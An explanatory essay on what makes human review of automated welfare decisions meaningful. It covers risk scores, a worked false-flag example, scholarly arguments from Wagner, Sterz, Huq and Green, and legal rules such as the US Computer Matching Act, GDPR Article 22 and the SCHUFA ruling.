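# Meaningful human agency in automated welfare decisions: correctness, fairness, efficiency and privacy

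## How an automated welfare decision is made, and how it goes wrong

An automated welfare decision is a decision about a person's benefits that software makes or largely determines. Public agencies have calculated benefit rates by computer for decades. Newer software also picks out claims for checking, sorts documents and answers questions from claimants, the people who apply for or receive a benefit. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, lists client support, back-office processing and fraud detection as common uses of artificial intelligence (AI) in *AI and the future of social protection in OECD countries* (2025). Agencies use these tools largely because they handle so many claims. The UK's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) pays around 24.3 million people, according to its *Fraud and error in the benefit system* (2026), and caseworkers, the staff who handle individual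 cases, cannot study every claim closely.

Even so, laws often require a person to take a meaningful part in such decisions. Involvement is meaningful when the person can understand the case, has the authority to change the outcome, and does so when the case calls for it. An official who approves the system's output without really examining it is rubber-stamping.

In the United States, financial penalties for making too many errors in SNAP, the food-stamp programme, are now pushing states towards more automation. Marketplace's *States are betting on AI to catch SNAP errors* (2026) describes states spending millions of dollars on untested systems that scan applications before benefits go out. A state with an error rate above 6% will have to cover up to 15% of the cost of its benefits, according to Michigan Public's *ACLU of Michigan questions use of AI in assessing SNAP payments* (2026). Michigan's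 rate was nearly 10%, and state officials used an AI tool to read 17,500 cases in three months.

### Rules, risk scores and language models

"AI" is a loose label in this field, and it covers software that works in quite different ways.

In a fixed-rule system, programmers write the conditions of a benefit into code, so the same facts always produce the same answer. OECD's *Effective use of AI in Social Security* describes in detail one such system in the Spanish region of Catalonia. A 2015 law there requires energy companies to maintain a basic supply to poor households that cannot pay. Every month the companies send municipalities a list of customers with overdue bills. The software then fetches data on each household, applies the eligibility rules and produces a pre-filled report. Someone who disagrees with the result can in principle trace which fact or rule produced it.

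A learned risk score is an estimate based on records of past cases. A model finds patterns in those records that went with error or fraud, then scores each new claim by how closely it fits them. Zajko (2023), in *Automated Government Benefits and Welfare Surveillance*, says that rules suit eligibility checks, while learned models are good at finding patterns, such as hidden signs of fraud. A high score means only that other people with similar records were more often in error, or that officials more often recorded them as such, so it is not a finding about the claimant.

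Language models, the technology behind ChatGPT, learn from large amounts of text and produce text in reply. According to Axios' *States are embracing AI to help manage safety-net programs* (2026), some states are introducing AI chatbots to answer questions about eligibility for Medicaid, the US health programme for people on low incomes. Such a system can give false answers in fluent prose. If it wrongly tells someone that she does not qualify, she may never apply, and the agency will have no decision on file to correct.

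### One claim, from form to appeal

An imaginary part-time cleaner with one child claims Universal Credit, the UK's monthly payment for people who are out of work or on a low income. She starts by supplying facts about her wages, rent, savings and household. Officials and designers have already shaped her case by choosing the questions and the permitted answers. A household that fits none of the menu options needs a caseworker who can record it some other way. Carney (2023) recounts in *The Automated Welfare State* that caseworkers in Ontario resorted to complicated workarounds to regain the discretion that new welfare software had taken from them.

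The agency next compares what the cleaner wrote with other records, a step known as data matching. Universal Credit automatically takes earnings data from the tax authority, and the award can change as a result. *You reap what you code* (2023), by the British charity Child Poverty Action Group (CPAG), has a section on how claimants challenge those changes. If the cleaner's employer reports a wage she never received, her payment can fall before anyone has checked the figure. An official can act here by asking her about the discrepancy. Carney contrasts a Swedish student-benefit programme, where case officers explained a mismatch and let people correct it at once, with Australia's unlawful "robodebt" scheme, which did not adequately explain its income calculations to the people it charged.

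Next, a rule, a data match or a risk score can flag the case for someone to check. DWP is testing a machine-learning model that helps choose which Universal Credit claims go to a Targeted Case Review, according to IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews*, and the department says its staff will always make the decisions on the cases selected. In October 2026 it had told Parliament, in a written answer in UK Parliament's *Social Security Benefits* (2026), that it does not use AI to refer claims "directly" for fraud investigation. Both statements can be true, since a review is not an investigation, but a review can easily lead to one. Tomlinson, Kasoulide and colleagues (2023) point out in *Targeted Case Reviews* that a claimant's failure to respond is enough to trigger a referral on suspicion of fraud.

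Months before a claim arrives, people decide which outcome a risk model should predict and how high a score must be to count, so these human choices are easy to miss. Fischer-Abaigar, Kern and colleagues explain in *Bridging the gap* that an agency with too few staff may act only on the top-ranked cases. They also describe how the scores go wrong. Training data may leave out hard-to-reach groups or describe a labour market that has since changed. Past decisions can also feed back into the model. If officials mostly checked one kind of claimant, they found most of their errors there, and a model trained on those files will send them back to the same people. IBTimes UK reports that, according to the Administrative Fairness Lab, a research group at York Law School, earlier DWP tools disproportionately flagged older people, disabled people and claimants from outside the UK.

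Human review follows, and its design varies widely. DWP's *Background Information and Methodology Note* (2026) sets out how the officers who produce its error statistics collate a claimant's records from several systems, look for discrepancies, and then usually interview the claimant by telephone with a detailed set of questions. DWP examined 13,043 claims this closely, about 0.05% of those in payment on the benefits it measured. Agencies also differ in what they show the reviewer. *We forced the DWP to explain its benefits fraud algorithm*, published by the campaign group Foxglove, reports that caseworkers for one DWP model receive a random mix of high-scoring and low-scoring cases and do not see the risk score. They therefore cannot defer to it. Caseworkers' authority to override a tool varies too. Carney notes that caseworkers in Germany, Switzerland, Greece and Slovenia keep ultimate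 control over the tools that sort unemployed people into risk bands, while Australian caseworkers have had little scope to override theirs.

Decisions made by people can also be wrong. When the US Social Security Administration (SSA) withholds benefits as a penalty for false statements or unreported facts, a field office employee makes the determination, according to the SSA Office of the Inspector General's *Administrative Sanctions and Benefit Withholding* (2026). Empire Justice Center's *OIG Audit of Reviewed Administrative Sanction Cases* reports that the auditors found errors by employees and systems in 168 of the 225 cases they sampled. That figure covers mistakes of every kind, so it doesn't measure how many people wrongly lost money.

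The agency now pays the award, changes it or stops it. Sometimes it suspends payment first and examines the case afterwards. *Risky business* (Stevens, 2022) cites a British MP who had heard from 29 constituents with suspended Universal Credit, the longest for 11 months. Payments can also stop without anyone judging the claimant. New Zealand began to require some people to reconfirm their circumstances every 52 weeks, and officials expected more of them to do so online than did. According to the Otago Daily Times' *Another bungle over benefits*, paper forms piled up and the ministry wrongly suspended the benefits of people whose replies were waiting to be processed. The ministry could not say how many people were affected.

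The last stage is an appeal, where a tribunal can consider the whole case afresh. Carney writes that tribunal members have the skill to untangle a computer-generated debt, but external appeals corrected only 0.05% of robodebts. People need time, confidence and usually some help to appeal, so a system that relies on appeals to find its errors will leave most of them uncorrected.

### Correct decisions and the two errors

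A correct decision is the one the law requires given the person's true circumstances. A decision can be wrong in two ways. A wrongful stop refuses or ends all or part of a payment the person is entitled to. A wrongful payment is too large or goes to someone who is not entitled to it.

Under this definition, a decision is correct if it follows the law as it stands, even if the law contains a mistake. Thousands of New Zealand pensioners missed a winter energy payment because the same reconfirmation law mistakenly covered that payment. An official who applied the law faithfully would still have decided correctly.

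Taxpayers initially bear the cost of a wrongful payment. DWP estimates that it overpaid £9.9 billion in the financial year ending 2026, or 3.2% of spending, and underpaid £1.2 billion. It recovered about £1.2 billion that year, which shifted some of the cost to claimants. Recovery can also be mistaken. DWP incorrectly recorded 26,000 carers as overpaid and pursued some of them for debt, according to the Public Accounts Committee's *DWP warned over extensive new bank account check powers*.

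When an agency wrongly stops a benefit, the claimant loses income immediately. Back payment months later restores the money, but it does not undo the arrears or borrowing that may have built up in the meantime. The agency spends less for as long as the stop lasts.

Official figures cover wrongful payments much better than wrongful stops. The National Audit Office's *DWP Report on Accounts 2025 26* (2026) notes that three of the four categories in which DWP reports fraud and error concern overpayment. DWP samples only claims in payment, so its sample excludes people it wrongly refused. To test whether this matters, DWP calculated that underpayments of Personal Independence Payment, a disability benefit, would rise by £8.4 million if refused claims were wrong as often as the claims it measured, and by £304.8 million in an extreme case that it does not consider plausible. It had no appeals data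 to run the full test for Universal Credit. These checks support DWP's view that its national underpayment estimate is about right, but they do not measure how many people it wrongly refused.

DWP's treatment of claimants who do not respond also skews its fraud figures. When a claimant in the sample does not engage with the review, DWP suspends the payment, ends the claim and counts the case as fraud. It looks at the case again after four months. Until recently it did not check the evidence of people who had returned to Universal Credit, so their cases were still counted as fraud. When it began checking this evidence and removing the assumed fraud where the evidence held up, its fraud estimate for the previous year fell by £130 million.

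### A worked example

Suppose an agency has 100,000 claims, of which 2,000 are ineligible. Its software flags 80% of the ineligible claims and 5% of the eligible ones, which sounds decent.

| | Ineligible | Eligible | All claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 1,600 | 4,900 | 6,500 |
| Not flagged | 400 | 93,100 | 93,500 |
| Total | 2,000 | 98,000 | 100,000 |

Of the 6,500 people flagged, 4,900, or about 75%, are entitled to their money. This happens even though the software wrongly flags only one eligible person in twenty, because there are 49 eligible people for every ineligible one.

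If the agency stops every flagged payment, it wrongly stops 4,900. If a reviewer checks each flagged case first and clears 90% of the wrongly flagged ones, 490 wrongful stops remain. If the reviewer clears only 1% of them, 4,851 remain. The two arrangements look identical on paper because in both a person examined every flagged case before the agency acted.

The comparison generously assumes that neither reviewer clears an ineligible claim. A reviewer who cleared every claim would make no wrongful stops, but would also make the software pointless. Suppose the careful reviewer mistakenly clears 10% of the ineligible claims and the careless one clears none of them. The careful reviewer then prevents 4,361 more wrongful stops and allows 160 more wrongful payments. An agency would prefer the careless reviewer only if it considered one wrongful payment at least as bad as 27 wrongful stops.

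The share of flags that are wrong depends on how common ineligibility is, so an accuracy figure from one benefit is a poor guide to another. DWP's reviews found that 7.0% of sampled Universal Credit claimants did not meet the eligibility criteria. At that rate, 45% of the people flagged by the same software would be flagged wrongly. If the target is any overpayment, even a partial one, the rate for Universal Credit is 21 in 100, and the share of wrong flags drops to 19%. For the State Pension, where 2 in 100 claims are overpaid, the share of wrong flags is back at 75%.

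Targeted Case Reviews offer a rough real-world comparison. Only 21% of them find a payment error, according to research by the Administrative Fairness Lab, while 24% of the Universal Credit claims in DWP's random sample were overpaid or underpaid. The targeting therefore seems to have done no better than random selection. Poor targeting may not be the cause, because the random-sample reviews may be more thorough and the programme began with lower-risk claims from the pandemic, according to CPAG's *DWP's Targeted Case Review*.

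The consequences of a flag matter as much as how often it is wrong. The OECD (2025) suggests that people will tolerate more false alarms when a prediction only sets the order of calls than when it leads to something more severe. For the 4,900, a short phone call would be a nuisance, but a suspended payment could mean missed rent. Tomlinson and colleagues expect reviews to bring distress and paperwork even for claimants whose award stays the same or goes up.

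### What the agency has to know

Every stage described so far uses personal information. Privacy here means a person's control over what the state learns about her and how it reuses that information. Three legal principles protect it. Data minimisation allows an agency to process only the personal data its purpose requires. Purpose limitation restricts its reuse of data that it or another body collected for a different purpose. Proportionality requires an intrusion to be justified by what it achieves.

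An early Dutch system compared the water use at an address with the number of people who claimed to live there, Zajko writes. Water companies hold meter readings for billing, and a household may use an unusual amount of water because of a leak or a sick child. In 2020, a Dutch court struck down the legislation behind SyRI, a later fraud-detection system, for breaching the right to privacy. Van Bekkum and Zuiderveen Borgesius (2021), in *Digital welfare fraud detection and the Dutch SyRI judgment*, caution that the ruling is tied to the circumstances of that case and is of little use for judging automated fraud detection in general.

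Consent offers claimants weak protection, because a person who needs the money for rent cannot freely refuse to hand over her bank statements. When DWP reviews a means-tested benefit, it asks for statements from all of the claimant's accounts. If she does not send them after several reminders, it suspends and eventually ends her benefit. DWP can now also compel banks to supply information that helps verify eligibility. In the OECD's survey of 27 countries, 32% of respondents trusted their government with the data it collects through digital tools and AI, and 37% did not.

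Yet asking permission has drawbacks for claimants too. Catalonia's old procedure involved five exchanges of data, three consent steps and a manual assessment, and by one estimate more than half of eligible households missed out on the support. The consortium that runs the new software wants to presume consent for essential benefits and let people opt out. More households would then keep their electricity, but they would have less control over what the municipality learns about them.

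Human review can also reduce errors while intruding on privacy. To clear the 4,900 people in the example, a reviewer has to find out why their records looked odd, which may mean asking entitled people about their partners, health or savings. The evidence therefore has to show whether a human reviewer brings wrongful stops down from about 4,851 towards 490 without approving claims that should fail, and whether the reviewer can do so without learning more about claimants than the decision requires.

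## What makes human involvement meaningful: the arguments

In the worked example, a person examined every flagged case, but the careful reviewer prevented 4,410 wrongful stops and the careless one only 49. Wagner (2019), in *Liable, but Not in Control*, calls the careless version "quasi-automation", in which people rubber-stamp the decisions of a system that otherwise runs by itself. Organisations have a legal reason to prefer this, because some safeguards cover only decisions that software makes alone, and adding a person who changes nothing can be enough to avoid them.

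### Seven signs of a rubber stamp

Wagner's cases come from outside the welfare system. Drivers of partly self-driving cars need about 10 seconds to regain basic control and 30 to 40 seconds to regain adequate control, by which time the car may have crashed. Police at borders search passengers whom software has picked out from airline booking records. In theory they may ignore a tip, but Wagner thinks this highly unlikely, partly because the police use each search to test the software. At Facebook, poorly paid moderators had a few seconds to judge each image, and another algorithm then checked their answers.

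Wagner derives seven criteria from these cases. All are matters of degree, and none has a threshold. To see how they apply to benefits, suppose the cleaner's employer has reported a wage she never received. Software flags her claim and sends it to a reviewer who has five minutes for each flag.

The less time a reviewer has, the more likely he is to rubber-stamp the flag. Five minutes is enough to read a screen, but not to phone the cleaner and wait while she finds her payslip. An agency has an obvious reason to set such a limit, because the 6,500 flags in the worked example take about 540 hours to review at five minutes each and 6,500 hours at an hour each.

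The reviewer also has to be qualified, which means knowing benefit law. He should also know how often flags of this kind are wrong, which his screen may not show. Wagner's criterion of support reflects the needs of the moderators, who looked at disturbing images all day and needed psychological help. A benefits reviewer may more often need a senior colleague to ask. Adaptation concerns whether the system serves the person or the person has to fit the system. If confirming a flag takes one click and clearing it takes a page of typing, the reviewer will soon confirm more flags to avoid the extra work.

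The reviewer must also have all the information relevant to a correct decision. Here the figure on his screen is in dispute, so another twenty minutes looking at it would not help him without the cleaner's account. This criterion is compatible in principle with data minimisation, since both are limited to relevant information. But a reviewer often can't tell which facts are relevant until he has seen them, and an agency that wanted its reviews to look thorough could give him the cleaner's whole banking history when one payslip would settle the flag.

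Under Wagner's criterion of liability, the warning sign is legal liability out of proportion to a person's control. Wagner argues that the more liability a person carries for failures, the more likely it is that the organisation put him there to take the blame. Taken alone, this seems wrong, because surgeons carry heavy liability and are not rubber stamps. But Wagner adds that people with more control should accept more liability and people with little control should not have to bear much. Our reviewer carries too much liability for his control if the agency disciplines him for missing a fraud that he had no time to investigate. Wagner's model is aviation, where European rules protect staff from punishment for mistakes consistent with their training, but not for gross negligence.

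Finally, the reviewer needs authority to change decisions and, in Wagner's words, "should actually do so on a regular basis". A reviewer who can clear a flag but cannot restart a suspended payment has only part of that authority.

By these standards, spending five minutes reviewing a disputed wage is probably quasi-automation, though five minutes could be plenty for a flag caused by a mistyped account number. An agency that sets one time limit for every kind of flag will therefore review some meaningfully and rubber-stamp others.

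### What the reviewer must be able to know, do and want

Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, start from what oversight is for. They take its main purpose to be reducing risk, and they set four conditions that a person must meet to do it:

- Causal power: he can make a real difference to the system or its effects. A stop button that does nothing doesn't count.
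- Epistemic access: he knows enough about the situation, including what the risk is and which action would avert it.
- Self-control: he can decide on any available course of action and carry it out. Exhaustion or a job too dull to hold anyone's attention can take this away.
- Fitting intentions: he wants to do the job properly, with due regard for everyone the system affects.

According to Sterz and colleagues, a person who meets the first three conditions is morally responsible for the outcome, and one who meets all four is effective. This helps to explain Wagner's worry about liability. If the reviewer could not have known that the wage was false, he was not morally responsible for stopping the payment, and punishing him will not improve the next decision. Sterz and colleagues caution that legal definitions of responsibility can differ from theirs.

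Most of Wagner's criteria describe what an employer provides. Sterz and colleagues also consider the reviewer's state of mind and motives, which matter in benefits decisions because a reviewer with ample time, good training and full authority could satisfy nearly all of Wagner's criteria while trying to meet a savings target. Sterz and colleagues give the example of a personnel manager who has to pick the best candidates and also correct unfairness in the hiring software. A benefits officer who must both cut overpayments and protect entitled people from having their benefits wrongly stopped faces a similar conflict.

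They also point out that accountability can backfire. Having to explain a decision may make a reviewer more attentive, but if he has to file a report only when he overrides the system, he may let a doubtful flag stand for fear that his explanation will look weak. An agency could reduce that pressure by also asking for reasons when he confirms a flag.

The condition of epistemic access requires a reviewer to know where the risk lies and what would avert it, but a reviewer who knows this already knows, more or less, which flags are wrong. The four conditions therefore give an agency a goal but leave open the hardest question, which is whether a person with a queue of cases can achieve it. Sterz and colleagues accept that words such as "sufficient" and "fitting" are vague, and they do not try to settle how effective oversight must be in a given setting.

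### What an override rate can show

Overrides, the human decisions that depart from the system's output, are easier to observe than motives and knowledge, and Wagner's last criterion suggests counting them. But the right number of overrides depends on how often the system is wrong.

The table below again covers the 6,500 flagged claims. An override means clearing a claim that the software would have stopped. In the first three rows, 4,900 of the flags are wrong, as before. In the last row, the software is nearly perfect and only 65 flags are wrong.

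| Reviewer | Overrides | Override rate | Wrongful stops left | Ineligible claims cleared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careless | 49 | 0.8% | 4,851 | 0 |
| Tosses a coin | 3,250 | 50% | 2,450 | 800 |
| Careful | 4,570 | 70% | 490 | 160 |
| Perfect, with near-perfect software | 65 | 1% | 0 | 0 |

The careless reviewer and the perfect one have almost the same override rate, and the reviewer who tosses a coin overrides half the flags without reading any. To judge a reviewer's work, an agency would have to know what share of the wrong flags he clears and what share of the correct ones he upholds. To find out, it has to establish the truth in a sample of cases, including some where the reviewer agreed with the software.

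A low override rate is hardest to interpret when the software is very good. Sterz and colleagues note that reliable systems encourage automation bias, the tendency to rely on a machine's output instead of finding and weighing the evidence oneself. When a system is almost always right, reviewers can reasonably turn their attention to something else, and this becomes a habit if nothing bad happens for a while. A reviewer who has confirmed 99 correct flags may well confirm the hundredth without looking, and his statistics would still be nearly as good as a perfect reviewer's.

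Green (2022), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, argues that if officials have to override a system often, the agency should improve it or stop using it. The careful reviewer's 70% override rate shows that he is doing his job, but also that the software is often wrong. It therefore seems better to require reviewers to override the system when a case calls for it than to require them to do so regularly. An override rate of 0.8% is still strong evidence of poor review where an independent check has found that three in four flags are wrong.

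### The case for human judgement

All this assumes that a person has something to add, and one reason to think so is that no set of rules can foresee every claimant's circumstances. Officials who apply policy to individuals have to treat everyone alike by following rules, but they also have to respond to the person in front of them. Green recounts that the political scientist Michael Lipsky called this an "essential paradox". Citing Reuben Binns, Green holds that individual justice requires human judgement wherever a decision depends on ethics and context. For example, if one claimant misses an appointment because of oversleeping and another because she is in hospital with her child, their records may be identical, and software given only those records has to treat them the same.

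Alkhatib and Bernstein (2019) argue in *Street–Level Algorithms* that officials and algorithms differ in when they can adjust to an unfamiliar case. An official can reconsider what a rule is for before she decides. An algorithm applies the boundary it has already learned, sometimes with great confidence, and can change only afterwards, if someone corrects it. For example, when Facebook began to allow pictures of breastfeeding, its moderators had to work out whether a picture counted if the baby wasn't eating. They argued about it and developed a rule, whereas the later image classifier removed whatever it had been trained to remove.

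Suppose a benefit claimant's employer pays December's wages early, so that two months' wages arrive in one month. The software registers a doubled income and cuts the award, but an official can see that the claimant is no better off.

The contrast in timing is weaker than it was in 2019. A current language model can reason through an unfamiliar case before it answers, and could probably spot the early payday. But it still has no official duty to the claimant, and no one can hold it to account for the result. Responsibility therefore remains a separate argument for human judgement. Wagner warns that rubber-stamping hides who is at fault, and that the software that effectively made the decision then goes unchanged because nobody treats it as responsible.

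Discretion does not always help the people who most need it. Alkhatib and Bernstein mention that women are less likely than men to ask for exceptions, so an official who grants every request could still produce unequal results.

### Huq's challenge to a right to a human decision

Huq, a law professor at the University of Chicago, concludes in *A Right to a Human Decision* that none of this justifies giving each person a legal right to have a human decide.

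The right to a human decision is hard to define because every machine decision already involves human choices. People choose the type of model, the data it learns from and the labels on those data. Huq therefore takes the right to mean that a person must step in after the software has classified someone.

On accuracy, Huq points out that American law guarantees an acceptable error rate across many cases, rather than a correct answer in each. Where people and software can both make a prediction, the software often makes fewer mistakes, and adding a human check can introduce new ones. Huq's example is criminal sentencing under the US federal guidelines, which Huq regards as a very simple algorithm. After the Supreme Court loosened the guidelines in 2005, differences between judges grew sharply, almost doubling in some places.

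Huq also doubts that a human decision is more dignified. In a busy welfare office, a powerful stranger may hear about your failings, rank you in a hurry and perhaps take a dislike to you. Some people would prefer an impersonal answer. Human review also affects privacy, since each additional reviewer is another person who reads the file.

The hardest case for this view is Catherine Taylor, an Arkansas woman who lost out on federal housing assistance because an automated background check wrongly flagged her. It took one conscientious official to find the mistake. Rubel, Castro and Pham explain in *What We Informationally Owe Each Other* that the screening company had attributed to her the criminal charges of another Catherine Taylor, in Illinois, and of a Chantel Taylor in Florida.

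Huq accepts that such cases are troubling but denies that a general right to human review is the remedy. People with bad claims will also ask for review, and those who ask are likely to have more money and education. A reviewer cannot easily tell honest appeals from dishonest ones, and any benefit she wrongly restores is money that someone in need could have had. Many benefit rules also depend on a fixed list of facts, so new reasons make no difference. If the law counts every wage received in a month, an official who ignores the early December payment breaks the law, even if ignoring it is sensible. Where the software leaves out something that does matter, Huq would rather the agency fix the software for everyone than correct one case at a time.

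Huq takes more seriously the complaint that software judges people by statistics about others. Huq does not object to using such statistics for predictions, since governments make seat belts compulsory on the same kind of evidence. Blaming someone for a past act is different, because the statistics do not depend on what that person did. Suppose that 90% of claimants with a certain pattern of records had an undeclared partner. An official who relies on that figure will reach the same conclusion about any claimant with that pattern, whether or not she has an undeclared partner. Penalties based on such evidence therefore give her no reason to behave honestly.

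Huq does not think this supports a general right, because most government uses of machine learning are predictions. In benefits, though, the same case can involve both a prediction, such as choosing whose claim to review, and a judgement about the past, such as finding that a claimant hid a partner last year. A risk score can be a reason to open an inquiry, but it can't replace a finding about what the claimant did.

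Huq proposes a right to a "well-calibrated machine decision" instead of a right to a human decision. This right would cover fair procedure, privacy and equality. Huq would also keep software out of decisions that involve moral judgement or have nothing measurable to predict.

Much of Huq's case on accuracy compares two ways of making a prediction, but a benefits reviewer can go beyond the file and ask the claimant. Taylor's problem was a record that belonged to someone else, and one conversation could have exposed it. Such checks matter more under a closed rule, where a single false entry can decide the whole case. Huq is right that review lets some bad claims through, but in the worked example careful review prevented far more wrongful stops than it added wrongful payments. His argument therefore works well against reviewers who second-guess a score, but is much weaker against those who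 find a missing fact. An audit might eventually stop the software from confusing people with similar names, but Taylor needed housing before then.

### Green's case against relying on oversight

Green studied 41 laws, guidance documents, court rulings and manuals on human oversight of government algorithms. Twenty restrict decisions that software makes alone, fourteen stress that officials keep their discretion, and seven call for oversight that is in some way "meaningful". None of the seven defines the word. Green's first criticism is that people mostly cannot provide the oversight these policies call for. The evidence for this claim comes largely from experiments and from records kept by courts and police forces.

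The other criticism, which would matter even if the evidence were less discouraging, is that human oversight can make it easier for an agency to adopt a system it should have rejected. An agency worried that a system is inaccurate or too rigid adds a human reviewer and stops worrying, but the errors remain if the reviewer cannot correct them.

Green finds this reasoning in *State v. Loomis*, a 2016 case in which the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges consult a risk score at sentencing as long as the score did not determine the sentence. The court upheld Loomis's sentence because, it said, the trial court would have imposed the same one without the score. But there is no point in using a score unless it changes some decisions, and the court's concerns about the score's quality apply to those decisions.

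Agencies can also present an algorithm as authoritative, then as merely advisory when it is criticized. Austria's employment service praised the objectivity and precision of the algorithm it uses to sort jobseekers, but called it a mere "second opinion" when critics objected. When something goes wrong, blame tends to fall on junior staff. After Detroit police arrested a man because of a false facial-recognition match, the police chief blamed sloppy investigative work, although he had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time.

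Green adds that even perfect oversight would not justify every system. For example, even if a reviewer caught every mistake made by software that compares water use with the number of people at an address, the agency would still be reading everyone's water meter. The reviewer would also make the practice harder to object to by making its results more accurate.

Green wants to move the main check from the individual reviewer to the institution, in two stages. Before using an algorithm, the agency would have to justify it in writing. Some uses should be prohibited. For the rest, the agency would have to show how much discretion the decision needs and how trustworthy the algorithm is for that task. If the decision needs little discretion and the algorithm is trustworthy, software should do most of the deciding, and too much human involvement could make the results worse. Catalonia's energy-poverty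 rules might fit this case. If the decision needs a lot of discretion and the algorithm is untrustworthy, people should decide alone. In mixed cases, people should decide by default, and the agency may use the algorithm only if research shows that it improves their decisions.

The same document must include evidence that the planned human oversight works. Green suggests testing the oversight in the laboratory, first with members of the public and then with the officials who would use the system, and monitoring it after launch. In the second stage, the agency publishes its justification and waits for democratic approval. City departments in Cambridge, Massachusetts, already need the council's consent to use surveillance technology, and Green would extend that kind of procedure to algorithms.

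The best reply is that institutional approval addresses how often a system makes errors but does not identify the errors in individual claims. A council could approve the worked example's software on excellent evidence and still not know that the cleaner's employer had misreported her wage. Somebody has to look for such errors case by case for as long as the system runs. Sterz and colleagues make a related point, warning against dismissing human oversight before anyone has settled what would make it effective. Green's proposal keeps human review wherever an agency can show that it works, so it is a strong argument against using untested review as an excuse but a much weaker one against review itself.

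Two practical doubts remain. SyRI, the Dutch fraud-detection system, had democratic approval through legislation, but a court struck that legislation down. Green also requires agencies to prove that their software improves on their staff's decisions, and makes human decision-making the default in doubtful cases. But officials make mistakes too, as the audit of American benefit penalties showed, so agencies should also have to measure how well their staff decide.

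### Officials, designers and claimants

Much of this disagreement comes from treating "the human" as one person. At least three kinds of people can affect whether the cleaner gets the right payment, and they act at different times.

Tschiatschek, Stamboliev and colleagues (2024), in *Challenging the Human-in-the-loop in Algorithmic Decision-making*, distinguish two kinds of decision-maker. A strategic decision-maker, such as a minister or the head of an agency, chooses the algorithm and the goals it should serve. A practical decision-maker, such as the reviewer, handles individual cases. In their example, an employment service predicts each jobseeker's chances of finding work and recommends who should get training. The leadership may want to encourage certain groups to improve their qualifications. Caseworkers who do not know this may try to help by reserving the training for whoever is most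 likely to get a job, which defeats the leadership's purpose.

This can happen even when caseworkers are allowed to override only a small share of the recommendations. Tschiatschek and colleagues prove that in some such cases the leadership will pick the wrong algorithm if it ignores what its caseworkers will do. One cautious solution is to work out the worst result that permitted overrides could produce under each algorithm and choose the algorithm whose worst result is best.

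In their model, success means achieving the leadership's goals. That is not quite the right test for benefits, because the law binds the minister as well as the caseworker. An official who overrides a system that is unlawfully cutting payments makes the correct decision, even though it frustrates the leadership's strategy.

Designers affect far more cases than any reviewer. Suppose they could halve the rate at which the example's software flags eligible people, from 5% to 2.5%, without missing more ineligible ones. Wrong flags would fall from 4,900 to 2,450, and even the careless reviewer would leave about 2,430 wrongful stops instead of 4,851. Designers also decide which records the software reads, so most of the intrusion on privacy happens before a reviewer opens a file. But designers cannot notice that one particular wage is false, and correcting the model later, after officials report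 the mistake, does not help the person already under suspicion.

Rubel and colleagues argue that organisations owe people information because people need it to run their own lives. Information lets people act on their values, which they call practical agency, and understand their situation and form their own view of it, which they call cognitive agency. Withholding it is therefore a wrong in itself, separate from the loss of a home or a payment, though other considerations can outweigh a person's claim to information.

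They illustrate this with Carmen Arroyo, who wanted her severely injured son Mikhail to move into her apartment so she could care for him. The building's manager ordered an automated background check. The report indicated that Mikhail had a disqualifying record, but it gave no date, offence or outcome, and the manager turned him down. Mikhail had never been convicted of a crime. The manager had full authority to accept him but no information to base that decision on. Arroyo could not contest the charge because no one could tell her what it was, whereas Catherine Taylor knew what she had to disprove.

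Notice alone is not enough, because an organisation can send it too late to be useful. Rubel and colleagues stress that people need time to respond to false information before it harms them. An agency may have good reason to keep a fraud model's threshold secret, but that does not justify hiding from the cleaner the wage figure it is about to use. If it shows her the figure and gives her a week to reply, she can send one payslip, and five minutes may then be enough for the reviewer. If it instead suspends her payment first and asks for all her bank statements, it will learn much more about her and may take longer to reach the same answer.

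## What laws and regulators require of the human reviewer

In the late 1970s, US federal agencies began comparing welfare rolls with payroll files, and people could lose money over a match that nobody had checked. The Computer Matching and Privacy Protection Act of 1988 forbids an agency to suspend, end, reduce or finally refuse a federal benefit because of such a match until it has independently verified the information. The agency must also notify the person of its findings and give her a chance to contest them. If the benefit program sets no deadline for replies, the agency must wait 30 days before acting.

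The Act requires the agency to verify the specific information it means to use by investigating and confirming how much income or property is involved, whether the person actually had it for her own use, and when. This would clear the cleaner, because she never had the money. Checking when people received their income would also have exposed the flaw in Australia's robodebt scheme, which spread a year's earnings evenly across fortnights, including some in which people had earned nothing. These checks intrude fairly little on privacy, because the agency has no reason under the rule to look beyond the disputed fact.

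A law on human review can regulate whether a reviewer is present, what powers the reviewer has, or what results the review produces. The 1988 Act mostly regulates the work the reviewer must do. It sets no qualifications, but an official who has really confirmed that the cleaner received the wage can't have approved the flag without checking it. The Act therefore comes closer to regulating results than most later laws do, although it doesn't require agencies to count the wrong matches that reviewers miss.

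The Act's duty to verify also has gaps. Each agency's Data Integrity Board, a committee of its own senior officials, can waive verification if the match shows only who someone is and what another federal programme pays them, and the board is highly confident that the data are accurate. The Act also covers only comparisons between sets of records, so the duty may not apply to a risk score that an agency calculates from its own files.

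### Article 22 and the SCHUFA ruling

European law focuses on the decision rather than the match. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data protection law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing with legal or similarly significant effects on them. The EU's Court of Justice reads this as a ban, so it applies even if a claimant does not invoke it. The ban has exceptions for contracts, explicit consent, and national laws that contain suitable safeguards. Benefits agencies mostly need the exception for national laws.

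The word "solely" could let an agency escape the ban by adding a person who approves decisions without really reviewing them. The EU's data protection regulators anticipated this, and warned in joint guidelines that an organisation "cannot avoid the Article 22 provisions by fabricating human involvement" (quoted in *Consultation Meaningful Human Intervention*, a 2025 Dutch draft). Under their test, the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision and must consider all the relevant data. This test overlaps with Wagner's criteria, but Wagner also expects the reviewer to use that authority regularly.

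Article 22 itself therefore governs presence, and the guidelines add powers. Neither sets a standard for how many mistakes the reviewer has to catch.

In December 2023 the Court ruled out another way of avoiding the ban. SCHUFA is a German company that scores how likely people are to repay their debts and supplies the scores to banks. After a bank refused someone a loan, the applicant asked SCHUFA how it had arrived at the score. SCHUFA gave only a general outline and argued that the bank had made the decision. In case C-634/21, the Court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise the applicant could not have got an explanation from anyone, because only SCHUFA had the information and it would not have counted as making a decision.

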